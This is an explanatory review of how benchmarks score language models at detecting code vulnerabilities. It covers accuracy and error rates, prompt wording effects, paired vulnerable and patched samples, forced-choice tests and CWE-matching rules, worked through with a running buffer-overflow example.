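Several independent reviewers re-examine each label without seeing one another's answers or the reasoning behind the original label. Disagreements go to adjudication and, if that fails, to human review. AWS repeats the process until reviewers contest fewer than 3% of the samples. It moves samples with disputed labels to an unscored pool instead of correcting them, so a wrong label can survive only if the reviewers make the same mistake. A human check of 100 random scored samples found no errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

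The labels are secret. Anyone can download the samples and submit predictions, but the 5,127 unscored samples are mixed in with the scored ones, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test.

AWS tested 12 models from five providers with two prompts. The direct prompt asks for a verdict. The name of the other, "proof-of-exploit", suggests that the model must show how an attack would work before it calls code vulnerable, although the announcement does not print the wording. These are the results for six of the models, direct prompt first:

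| Model | Accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.3% → 79.3% | 41.5% → 24.9% | 5.2% → 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.2% → 77.7% | 81.0% → 10.1% | 1.5% → 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.8% → 72.2% | 84.2% → 10.2% | 1.1% → 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% → 58.9% | 92.5% → 58.6% | 0.9% → 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 32.5% | 0.2% → 16.4% |
| Mistral Large | 52.2% → 65.5% | 99.0% → 49.3% | 0.0% → 20.6% |

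With the direct prompt, all 12 models caught at least 94.8% of the vulnerable samples, mostly because they labeled nearly everything vulnerable. Mistral Large behaved almost like a program that always gives the same answer. Proof-of-exploit prompting lowered every model's false positive rate, by 17 to 74 points, but raised every model's false negative rate, to between 7% and 44%. AWS considers rates below 10% on both necessary for production use, and no combination of model and prompt met that standard. The environment-gated cases were even harder, because models flagged the code without accounting for the network rule beside it.

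Scores from the direct prompt are a poor guide to which model is better, because the prompt affects accuracy so much. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 23.5 points of accuracy with the direct prompt but by only 3.5 points with the prompt that made models justify an exploit. All 12 models were more accurate with the second prompt, but this does not prove that it improved their judgement. On a balanced set, a model that flags almost everything scores close to 50% however well it can separate the samples, so it can gain accuracy just by flagging less. Opus 4.8's gain does show that it could separate the samples much better than its direct score of 53.8% suggested.

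The main objection to the benchmark concerns the choice of samples. AWS generated each one, tested it on leading models and made it harder if they got it right. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* that AWS excluded samples that models could easily classify. GPT-5.6 Sol's FPR of 92.5% therefore applies to safe samples selected to mislead models, and the model would not necessarily flag the same share of safe functions in an ordinary project. Comparisons between models are less affected, but the selection probably disadvantages the models that AWS used to filter the samples more than others.

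AWS also defends its use of a single prompt. Commercial tools usually run a model many times, let it use other programs, and check its findings. AWS argues that these steps hide whether the model itself understands the code. It also argues that, because no test can confirm that code is safe, asking again only repeats the same judgement, and a model that cannot recognise an effective protection in one pass won't learn to do so in more passes.

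The argument is strongest when the prompt already contains everything the model needs, as AWS's samples are meant to. It is weaker for functions taken from a repository, where further steps bring in new facts, as DREA's searches did. In the table, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 60% with one single-pass prompt and 78% with another, which also weakens the claim that one pass measures a model's own understanding. AWS acknowledges that it did not test purpose-built systems with tools and several rounds of validation.

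### When vulnerable code is rare

Claude Opus 5's direct result looks usable on a balanced set. Out of 100 vulnerable and 100 safe samples, the model would flag about 94.8 of the vulnerable ones and 41.5 of the safe ones, for a precision of 94.8 / (94.8 + 41.5), or about 70%.

Now suppose that one function in a hundred is vulnerable and that the two error rates stay the same. A codebase of 10,000 functions has 100 vulnerable ones, and the model finds about 95. It also flags 41.5% of the 9,900 safe functions, which is about 4,109 false alarms. Precision is 95 / (95 + 4,109), or about 2%. The MCC falls from 0.57 on the balanced set to 0.11.

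Even a model that just met AWS's standard of 10% on both rates would have a precision of only 8% here. It would report 90 real flaws and raise 990 false alarms. A model that finds 95 of the 100 flaws would need an FPR just under 1% for half its reports to be correct. This is why Ding and colleagues set such a low cap and consider neither accuracy nor F1 suitable for judging a practical tool.

The 2% figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because ordinary safe functions are easier to judge than the ones AWS selected. If only one safe function in ten were as deceptive as AWS's samples and the model judged all the others correctly, its FPR would fall to about 4% and its precision would rise to about 19%. Calculating precision on a real codebase from benchmark error rates requires knowing both how rare vulnerabilities are and how many safe functions look dangerous.

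### Same code, different wording

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code fixed and changed the text around it. They tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and their 435 patched versions. In one experiment, the prompt said either that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly or that missing a vulnerability can lead to a security breach. The task was otherwise identical. The warning produced these increases over the reassuring version:

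| Model | Increase in recall | Increase in FPR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 35.0 points | 36.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 points | 21.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9 points | 20.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.6 points | 18.7 points |

Recall and the FPR rose together, so the models flagged more code without getting better at telling the two versions apart. Most of the difference came from the reassuring sentence, which lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. The warning left recall almost unchanged, perhaps because a request to review code for vulnerabilities already implies that missing one is bad.

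Other irrelevant details also changed the verdicts. Most models flagged more code when the prompt attributed it to a junior developer instead of a principal security engineer. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that an earlier scan had marked the code "vulnerable" instead of "safe" raised its recall by 28 points and its FPR by 32. The same change lowered GPT-5.2's recall by 9 points. Shahriar and colleagues also found that models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw. They allowed only ten words of explanation, which may have limited the models' reasoning, so longer answers might be steadier.

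A benchmark's wording therefore also sets the model's operating point, so two benchmarks can correctly measure very different recall for the same model on the same code.

### Asking about one named weakness

Some benchmark prompts ask whether the code contains one particular type of weakness. The prompt in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) asks only about CWE-22 in a PHP file from CVE-2022-24715. CWE-22 is a weakness that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. The question is the same for the file before and after the patch.

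A label of vulnerable or not vulnerable covers only the known flaw. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of how to train models for vulnerability detection, points out that a patched sample may contain other vulnerabilities that nobody has recorded. A model that correctly reports one of them would be wrong according to the label. The study's rubric therefore counts a patched sample as correctly judged if the model reports only unrelated types of weakness.

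Naming the weakness does not remove every ambiguity. The answer to whether the patched example contains CWE-120 could fairly be yes, because the unchecked copy in `store_name` is still a weakness. Naming the weakness also reveals part of the answer, as do the lists of candidate types in some prompts, such as the list Li and colleagues use.

Naming the correct weakness in the question can greatly change how often a model calls code vulnerable while barely changing its accuracy. On the older kernel samples of Zibaeirad and Vieira, Mistral (a 7-billion-parameter model) flagged 88% of the vulnerable code when the question was open and 20% when it named the weakness. The share of patched code it recognised as not vulnerable rose from 11% to 74%, so its average accuracy stayed close to 50%. CodeLlama went from flagging 76% of the vulnerable code to flagging 92%, also with accuracy near 50%.

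### What fine-tuning changes

Zibaeirad and Vieira concluded that fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on labelled vulnerabilities, mainly shifts its threshold for calling code vulnerable and leaves its way of deciding unchanged. They fine-tuned three models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on five datasets each, then tested the 15 resulting models on their kernel samples. None had an overall accuracy above 50.4%.

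Llama 3.1 is the clearest example of training that changes a model's leaning without improving its accuracy. Before training, it flagged 31% of the older vulnerable samples and recognised 68% of the patched ones. After training on PrimeVul it flagged 1% and recognised 98%, and after training on another dataset, VDISC, it flagged 90% and recognised 7%. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% before training to 48.6% with PrimeVul and 49.7% with VDISC. Zibaeirad and Vieira describe a model's initial leaning as resistant to correction, but training on VDISC reversed Llama 3.1's.

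Qwen3-4B is an apparent exception, since its overall accuracy rose from 12% to between 40% and 50%. Before training, it gave a verdict on only about a third of the samples. Training taught it to answer, which raised its score because the benchmark counts a missing verdict as an error. Its gains were also about the same for weakness types that appeared in the training labels and those that did not, which is hard to explain if it had learned to recognise particular flaws.

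The result applies to fairly small models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Larger models, cleaner labels or training that rewards correct reasoning might still give better results.

### Allowing "not enough information"

A verdict of "safe" can mean that the model found the code safe or that it had too little evidence to call the code vulnerable, and this difference affects scores. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 more often avoided answering "vulnerable" when the answer depended on code they could not see, while Gemini more readily based its verdict on evidence in the function itself. In one case, only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the label, "safe", and it did so because confirming the flaw required a missing helper function. The study treats this sample as ambiguous and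 the other models' answers as not necessarily wrong.

For `store_name` on its own, the best answer is "not enough information", but a yes-or-no format rules it out. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which introduces a specialised detection model, found that many PrimeVul samples lack the context for a reliable judgement. To help filter samples, it used a separate prompt that asks whether the context is sufficient and which functions are missing. For `store_name`, a good response to that prompt would be "no", followed by a request for the function's callers.

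*Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) added a "not sure" label to tests on 593 real C and C++ vulnerabilities. A prompt that made models reason and then check their conclusion reduced the share of responses with this label from 20.3% to 9.1%. The label also covers responses that failed to follow the instructions, so the drop could reflect better formatting as well as less doubt.

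The rubric must then specify how to score an abstention. If it counts as an error, a model scores better by guessing. If the rubric ignores it, a model can protect its score by answering only the easy samples. Reporting accuracy together with coverage, the share of samples answered, makes both effects visible. Qwen3-4B answered 37% of the older kernel samples and was right on 14% of the total, or about 39% of those it answered. Its abstentions did not single out the samples it would have got wrong.

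### Asking for confidence

An evaluator could plot more of the curve from stated confidences than from verdicts by changing the threshold afterwards. With Zibaeirad's reason-and-check prompt, the model states its confidence from 0% to 100%. These figures are most useful if they are calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80%.

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, used the expected calibration error to measure how closely models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. They sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and was right 20% of the time would have an error of 0.8. They found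 widespread overconfidence in tests of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. However, those models were judging the security of code they had just written, which may be harder to assess fairly than someone else's code.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for sorting samples, as when it assigns "50%" to every sample in a balanced set. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) therefore tests whether the scores of code models support selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its score is high enough and leaves the rest to a person. Coarse scores also make it harder to limit false alarms. If a chat model assigns "95%" to several hundred safe functions, any threshold at or below 95% will exceed a cap of 126 false alarms.

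### Repeated runs that disagree

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical runs, although Gemini came close. Averages over thousands of samples hide much of this variation because changes in opposite directions cancel out, but it still affects a developer who scans one program once.

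*The History Is the Detector* (2026) scanned one version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same agent and settings. The agent's possible verdicts on a location included "buggy" and "unknown". On average, three runs together found 76% of everything the ten runs reported, and five runs found 86%. Of the findings that several judgements within a run supported, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of findings that rested on a single judgement.

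Repeated scans may report real flaws more consistently than false ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, ran each scan five times and compared the reports with those of Snyk's own code scanner. Of 158 distinct findings that matched the scanner's, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of 161 that did not match, 22 (14%) appeared in all five and 80 appeared in one. The unmatched findings were not necessarily false, since the scanner may have missed real flaws. The flaws it does catch may also be more obvious, which could explain why they recurred more often.

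Agreement figures need a baseline too. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that an average of 81% of the ten runs for each prompt reached the most common verdict. With two possible verdicts, that share cannot fall below 50%, so 81% shows less agreement than it seems to. The models also generated the code in that pipeline, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the code.

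Repeated runs can also turn a model's verdicts into a rough score. If a model calls a function vulnerable in seven runs out of ten, an evaluator can treat that as 0.7 and vary the number of votes required to call the function vulnerable. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) did something similar with votes from different models, raising the agreement needed from 30% to 80%. Higher thresholds generally improved recognition of patched code and slightly reduced detection of vulnerable code. The study used 60% for the rest of its tests.

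## Comparing verdicts on vulnerable and patched versions of the same code

A new prompt or extra training often makes a model flag more of both the vulnerable and the safe code. A benchmark can expose this by asking about a vulnerable piece of code and its patched version separately, then scoring the two verdicts together. The versions share nearly all their text, so a model that reacts only to the general look of the code gives both the same answer and gets one wrong.

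### The four outcomes of a pair

Ding and colleagues introduced this test with PrimeVul, from which they formed 5,480 pairs. They kept only pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. The model judges each version without seeing the other, and every pair has one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Verdict on the vulnerable version | Verdict on the patched version |
|---|---|---|
| P-C (correct) | vulnerable | safe |
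| P-V (both vulnerable) | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| P-B (both benign) | safe | safe |
| P-R (reversed) | safe | vulnerable |

In the running example, a model earns P-C if it connects the length check in `handle_request` with the copy in `store_name`. It gets P-V if it reports the unchecked `strcpy` both times, and P-B if it overlooks the copy both times. It gets P-R if it misses the overflow in the first program and then flags the second, perhaps because it misreads the new check as off by one.

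The model in the previous section that rated the two programs 0.8 and 0.7 would get P-V, P-C or P-B, depending on its threshold, but never P-R. A model with steady ratings reverses a pair only if it rates the patched version more dangerous.

### What guessing scores

Consider a model that answers "vulnerable" with probability p, whichever version it sees. If its two answers are independent, the outcomes have these probabilities:

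P-V = p²

P-B = (1 − p)²

P-C = p(1 − p)

P-R = (1 − p)p

If a model guesses "vulnerable" with probability p regardless of the code, its expected P-C (both verdicts correct) and P-R (both verdicts wrong) are equal. Both peak at 25% when p = 0.5, so the often-quoted chance level of 25% is the highest P-C a guesser can expect. A guesser that says "vulnerable" 90% of the time can expect a P-C and P-R of only 9% each, and a P-V (both versions called vulnerable) of 81%.

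Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, use P-C minus P-R, which they call the net score. A guesser that flags each function with probability p has an expected net score of zero for any p, but its F1 is 2p / (1 + 2p), which rises toward 0.67 as p approaches 1.

The net score is also easy to relate to the measures in the previous section. Recall is P-C + P-V, and the false positive rate is P-V + P-R. When we subtract one from the other, P-V cancels out:

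recall − FPR = P-C − P-R

On a set of pairs, the net score also equals twice the accuracy minus one, so it gives the same information as accuracy, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Pairs are still useful because they supply safe samples that closely resemble the vulnerable ones, and because the four outcomes show whether a model errs toward calling code vulnerable or safe.

Models tend to give the same verdict on both versions because the code is nearly identical. Compared with independent answers, this moves pairs out of P-C and P-R and into P-V and P-B. If a model cannot tell the versions apart, P-C and P-R fall by the same amount, so its net score remains zero.

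### PrimeVul's pairs in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 Ding and colleagues tested models on 564 PrimeVul pairs. StarCoder2, after training on PrimeVul, got 2.3% of the pairs right and called both versions safe in 88.3%. GPT-4 did best, getting 12.9% right when told to reason step by step. Ding and colleagues judged this no better than random guessing, which got 22.7% right in their test. GPT-4's net score of 4.6 points was slightly better than a guesser's, but the margin of error with this many pairs is about 4 points.

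In 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven newer models on 200 pairs from the same benchmark. They asked each model for three verdicts on each version and took the majority. The table shows six of the seven, with the two GPT results from 2024 for comparison. All figures are percentages of pairs, and the differences for 2026 were calculated from unrounded values.

| Model | P-C | P-R | P-C − P-R |
|---|---|---|---|
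| GPT-3.5, step by step (2024) | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, step by step (2024) | 12.9 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 4 | 14 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

The 2026 P-C values are uncertain by about 5 points either way, so most of the ranking is unreliable. The prompts and the choice of pairs also changed between the two years. Even so, the best model judged fewer than one pair in five correctly, and a model with only 8 billion parameters did about as well on P-C as the leaders. The comparison leaves out more recent models, such as Claude Opus 5, which AWS tested.

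The test is part of the problem, because some PrimeVul labels are wrong and many functions cannot be judged without the code around them. Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs. They also cite a system of several model agents that first writes out how the code should behave. It judged 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs correctly, far more than any single model given only a function.

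### Models that give the same answer twice

Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested the seven models on a larger set of 1,000 C and C++ pairs. It includes 423 from PrimeVul, and half of the set consists of vulnerabilities that somebody has reproduced by running the code. The four outcomes are again percentages of pairs:

| Model | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | P-C − P-R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 0.67 |
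| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 12.6 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 of the seven models, mostly because it called both versions vulnerable in 82% of pairs. A program that always answers "vulnerable" gets the same score. Across six benchmarks and seven models, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with P-V, the share of pairs in which a model calls both versions vulnerable, but only 0.16 with P-C, the share in which it labels both versions correctly.

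P-C can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 63% of all the functions, and random guessing at that rate would give a P-C of about 23%. Opus 4.8 got 17.7%, which looks worse than guessing. But guessing would also reverse 23% of pairs, while Opus 4.8 reversed 1.9%. Its verdicts on the two versions differed in only a fifth of the pairs, and it was right in nine out of ten of those. Qwen3-8B has a higher P-C, but it was right in only 65% of the pairs where its verdicts differed.

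Cichoń and Dmitruk ran 61 smaller open models on the same pairs, bringing the total to 68. For 64 of the 68, the verdicts on the vulnerable and patched versions matched more often than independent answers would. The net scores of 37 models were too close to zero to distinguish from guessing. Seven models with special security training did no better, with net scores between −3 and +4 points.

Some models tend to call both versions vulnerable, while others tend to call both safe. *TREAT* (2025), a broader evaluation of code models, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro called both versions vulnerable in 72.4% of PrimeVul pairs, while Qwen2.5-72B called both safe in 81.3%. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports that yes-or-no answers were identical for the two versions in 72% to 97% of pairs from another dataset, PatchEval.

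Technical details of the test mattered less than the choice of metric. P-C changed by a median of 0.1 points when Cichoń and Dmitruk had a language model extract each verdict from the full response instead of taking it from a required first line. A tight limit on response length can do more harm. At 1,024 tokens, PrimeVul's original limit for step-by-step answers, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict for 19.3% of samples.

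### Unrelated safe code and patched code

Many benchmarks take their safe samples from ordinary functions unrelated to the vulnerable ones. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much easier this makes the task. Its framework, TrapEval, merges the C and C++ code of DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes into two datasets that share 24,747 vulnerable functions. V2P (vulnerable to patched) adds 19,418 patched versions, and V2N (vulnerable to normal) adds 19,418 unrelated functions.

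They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on both. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, trained to give only a verdict:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Recall | FPR | Recall − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2N | V2N | 83.7% | 84.4% | 22.8% | 61.6 points |
| V2N | V2P | 72.7% | 97.5% | 94.4% | 3.1 points |
| V2P | V2P | 66.1% | 72.4% | 62.5% | 9.9 points |
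| V2P | V2N | 65.9% | 77.1% | 74.9% | 2.2 points |

The model trained on unrelated code seemed able to find vulnerabilities, but it also flagged 94% of the patched versions as vulnerable. The other four models behaved in the same way. F1 fell only from 84% to 73%, which understates the drop in performance, because V2P has more vulnerable functions than patched ones and a program that always answers "vulnerable" would score about 72%. The model trained on pairs did slightly better on other pairs, but it could hardly separate vulnerable functions from unrelated ones.

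The 94% may be somewhat too high. Both tests draw on the same vulnerable functions, yet the V2N model's recall rose from 84% to 97% when it was tested on V2P. If Huang and colleagues split the two datasets separately, many vulnerable functions in the V2P test could have been in the V2N training data. The model might then flag a patched function because it memorized the vulnerable version, which would not happen with new code.

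Huang and colleagues also trained the models to write out their reasoning before the verdict, using explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote after being given the correct answers. This reduced Llama 3.1's false positive rate on patched code from 94.4% to 64.6%, mostly because the model flagged less code overall. Its recall also fell, from 97.0% to 69.4%, so the gap between the two rates grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 points.

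One proposed explanation, called the Semantic Trap, is that a model learns what vulnerable functions tend to look like and do, but not what causes the flaw. If so, a model should do worse when the vulnerable and patched versions are more alike. CodeBLEU measures this similarity by comparing the code's wording, syntax and data flow. Qwen3-8B, trained to give only a verdict, had an F1 of 50.4% on the most similar pairs (CodeBLEU above 0.95) and 63.1% on pairs scoring 0.75 to 0.80.

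The link is weak, with rank correlations between −0.03 and −0.07 across the five models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that tiny differences are harder for anyone to judge, including human experts, so the trend does not show that the models rely on the size of the change. They have more direct evidence from edits that don't change what the program does. Renaming parameters, inserting comments and similar edits lowered the F1 of verdict-only models by 3.9 to 7.2 points.

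### Rating the patched version as more dangerous

Some detectors return a probability instead of a verdict, so an evaluator can compare the two versions without choosing a threshold. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with PairRank, the percentage of pairs in which the vulnerable version gets the higher probability, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 50%, and four small code models fine-tuned on PrimeVul all scored below that, so they more often gave the fixed version the higher probability.

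Bian and colleagues trace this mainly to length. In PrimeVul's training data, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. A detector can therefore score well by treating long functions as suspicious. But the fixed version is longer in 81.1% of the training pairs. When Bian and colleagues added meaningless comments to a vulnerable function, its vulnerability rating rose. When the fix lengthened the function by more than 15%, one of the models, CodeBERT, rated the vulnerable version higher in only 25.8% of pairs.

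The fix in the running example lengthens `handle_request` from four lines to six, so a detector that tends to score longer code as more vulnerable could easily rate the safe version higher. Bian and colleagues' method, which weakens the effect of length, raised PairRank to 59.4%. But these detectors are small classifiers, and a chat model that explains its verdict may go wrong for other reasons.

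Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on language models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. For six models, the classifier ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one in 81% to 82% of pairs, while the models' written verdicts were equivalent to 50% to 57%. This suggests that the activations contain information about the difference that the answers do not reflect. However, length could explain some of this result, since always calling the shorter version vulnerable would be right in 87.5% of these pairs. When the two versions had nearly the same length, classifiers for 67 models still had a median of 78%. In pairs where the patch removed code, the median fell to 55%, close to chance. The classifiers seem to depend on code that patches add. Such code is useful evidence of a fix, but detecting it is not the same as recognising a vulnerability.

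### Showing the model both versions

In a forced choice, the model sees the vulnerable and patched versions together and must choose which is vulnerable. It cannot call both vulnerable or both safe, which rules out P-V and P-B, and random guessing scores 50%. A leaning towards "vulnerable" has no effect because it applies equally to both options. The model that rated the running example 0.8 and 0.7 would choose correctly whatever its threshold. The format can introduce a bias towards whichever option comes first, but the evaluator can cancel it by randomizing the order.

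Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026), in *TOSSS*, use this format for a benchmark whose name stands for Two-Option Secure Snippet Selection. They took 500 C and C++ functions and 500 Java functions from MegaVul, a collection of code from before and after CVE fixes. One prompt asks which version the model prefers, without mentioning security, and the other asks for the most secure one. The score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the fixed version. These are the C and C++ results for eight of the 14 models:

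| Model | Security not mentioned | Asked for the most secure version |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.878 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.864 | 0.884 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.858 | 0.890 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.752 | 0.798 |
| Codestral 2508 | 0.680 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.652 | 0.660 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.480 | 0.548 |

Mentioning security in the prompt raised the average only from 0.756 to 0.777, and the Java scores were similar. Codestral, a model specialised for coding, did worse when asked for security.

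These scores are much higher than those for separate verdicts. DeepSeek V3.2, which was tested both ways, ranked 66% of pairs correctly in the forced choice. Its net score of 2.6 points for separate verdicts on the 1,000 pairs is equivalent to ranking 51% correctly. The two tests used different pairs, so the gap is only rough evidence that comparing versions is easier than judging each one alone.

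A forced choice gives the model two large hints: one version is worse, and the flaw has something to do with the lines that differ. In CVE-2019-12111, one of Damie and colleagues' examples, a function could crash when it copied from a null pointer. The fix adds a null check to an existing condition. A model can identify the patched version by its extra check without determining whether a null pointer could ever reach the function.

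The highest scores could come largely from a preference for longer functions. If fixes in MegaVul lengthen functions as often as they do in the PrimeVul training pairs or in Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs, always choosing the longer version would score between about 0.81 and 0.88, roughly what the best models achieved. Damie and colleagues compare the models only with random guessing, so their results cannot show how much the models gained from understanding the code. Testing the models on pairs of equal length, or on fixes that remove code, would help to settle this.

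### When the patched version is a poor reference

All these scores depend on the fix removing the vulnerability, which Bian and colleagues call the assumption of fix validity. Suppose the developer in the example had written `strlen(name) > 16` instead of `strlen(name) >= 16`. A name of exactly 16 characters would still get through, and `strcpy` would write its terminating null byte just past the end of `buf`. A careful model would call both versions vulnerable, and the benchmark would record a P-V, the same outcome as for a model that flags everything.

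An unrecorded flaw in the patched code has the same effect. For example, if `name` could be a null pointer, the patched program would crash at its new call to `strlen`, and a model that reported this would again get a P-V. *From SFT to RL* avoids the problem by ignoring reports of unrelated weaknesses, but this requires the model to name a weakness as well as give a verdict.

Paired tests can also be harder or easier than real review. A developer auditing an existing program sees one version of each function, as in the P-C test, but few of those functions are near copies of vulnerable code. The false alarm rate on patched versions therefore overstates how often a model would flag ordinary functions, as it did in TrapEval. A developer reviewing a proposed change sees both versions, as in a forced choice, but isn't told that either one is vulnerable.

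PrimeVul's choice of pairs narrows the test further. It leaves out vulnerable functions that the fix deleted, and its 80% rule excludes larger rewrites. Even the two versions of `handle_request` might fail that rule, because the added check is more than half as long as the original function.

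## Naming the type of weakness

A correct verdict that code is vulnerable does not show which flaw the model found. Some benchmarks therefore also require a CWE number and compare it with the answer key's number, which usually comes from the CVE record. CWE entries overlap, so a model can describe a flaw correctly and still give a number that differs from the key.

### The levels of the CWE hierarchy

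CWE describes weaknesses at four levels of detail. A pillar is the most abstract and stands for a whole theme, such as CWE-707, Improper Neutralization. A class is more specific but usually independent of any language or technology. A base has enough detail to suggest ways of detecting and preventing the weakness. A variant concerns a particular kind of product, usually one language or technology. CWE also has categories, which are groups of entries with something in common and are not weaknesses themselves.

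At least five entries fit the running example:

| Entry | Level | What it describes in the example | MITRE's advice on using it for real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-20, Improper Input Validation | class | `handle_request` does not check the name's length | discouraged |
| CWE-119, Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer | class | the program uses memory outside `buf` | discouraged |
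| CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write | base | the program writes past the end of `buf` | allowed with review |
| CWE-120, Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input | base | `strcpy` copies without checking the size | allowed with review |
| CWE-121, Stack-based Buffer Overflow | variant | `buf` is on the stack | allowed |

All five are true of the same program, but they differ in how general they are and in which part of the flaw they describe. Real records can also list more than one number. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists both CWE-121 and CWE-787 for CVE-2023-41208, a stack overflow in a D-Link network device.

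MITRE prefers the base and variant levels for labelling real vulnerabilities, and it advises against using *CWE-119* and *CWE-20*. According to the guidance that GCVE reproduces, people often choose CWE-20 in reports with little information when a more specific entry would fit. But MITRE warns in *CWE-121* against forcing a flaw into a lower level just to follow this preference.

In April 2026 MITRE revised its notes on CWE-787, which now call for careful review and list CWE-120 and CWE-121 among the possible better fits. The example's answer key, CWE-787, is therefore acceptable but no longer the obvious first choice. A model that answered CWE-121 would follow MITRE's current advice more closely, but an exact comparison with the key would mark it wrong.

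MITRE also notes that an out-of-bounds write usually results from an earlier weakness, which in the example is the missing length check. Similarly, the entry for CWE-20 says that improper validation can precede CWE-119. A model that answers CWE-20 may therefore have identified the cause of the weakness listed in the answer key.

### Exact, related and shared-category matches

The simplest rule gives credit only for the number in the key. A parent-or-child rule also accepts an entry directly above or below it in the hierarchy. A shared-category rule accepts any entry in the same category as the key, for example CWE-1399, which covers memory safety. With CWE-787 as the key, the five answers score as follows:

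| Answer | Exact match | Parent or child | Shared category (CWE-1399) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-787 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CWE-121 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CWE-120 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CWE-119 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CWE-20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact rule gives no credit to either CWE-121 or CWE-20. The looser rules credit CWE-121, but they give the same mark to the vaguer CWE-119. None of the three rules credits CWE-20, although the developer's fix added the validation whose absence CWE-20 describes.

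The parent-or-child column depends on which version of the CWE hierarchy, called a view, the evaluator uses. The table uses the Research Concepts view, where CWE-120 is a child of CWE-787. In the simplified view for labelling published vulnerabilities, both are children of CWE-119, so CWE-120 would no longer get credit. Neither would CWE-121, which has no parent in that view. Besides the key, only CWE-119, which MITRE discourages, would still get credit. In another view, according to GCVE's *CWE 119*, CWE-119 is a child of CWE-20, so an evaluator using that view with CWE-119 as the key would accept CWE-20.

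The choice of rule can also change which model scores higher. Suppose two models are tested on 100 overflows like the example, all with CWE-787 as the key. Model A always answers CWE-119. Model B answers CWE-787 for 60 of them and CWE-416, Use After Free, for the other 40.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 60% |
| Parent or child | 100% | 60% |
| Shared category (CWE-1399) | 100% | 100% |

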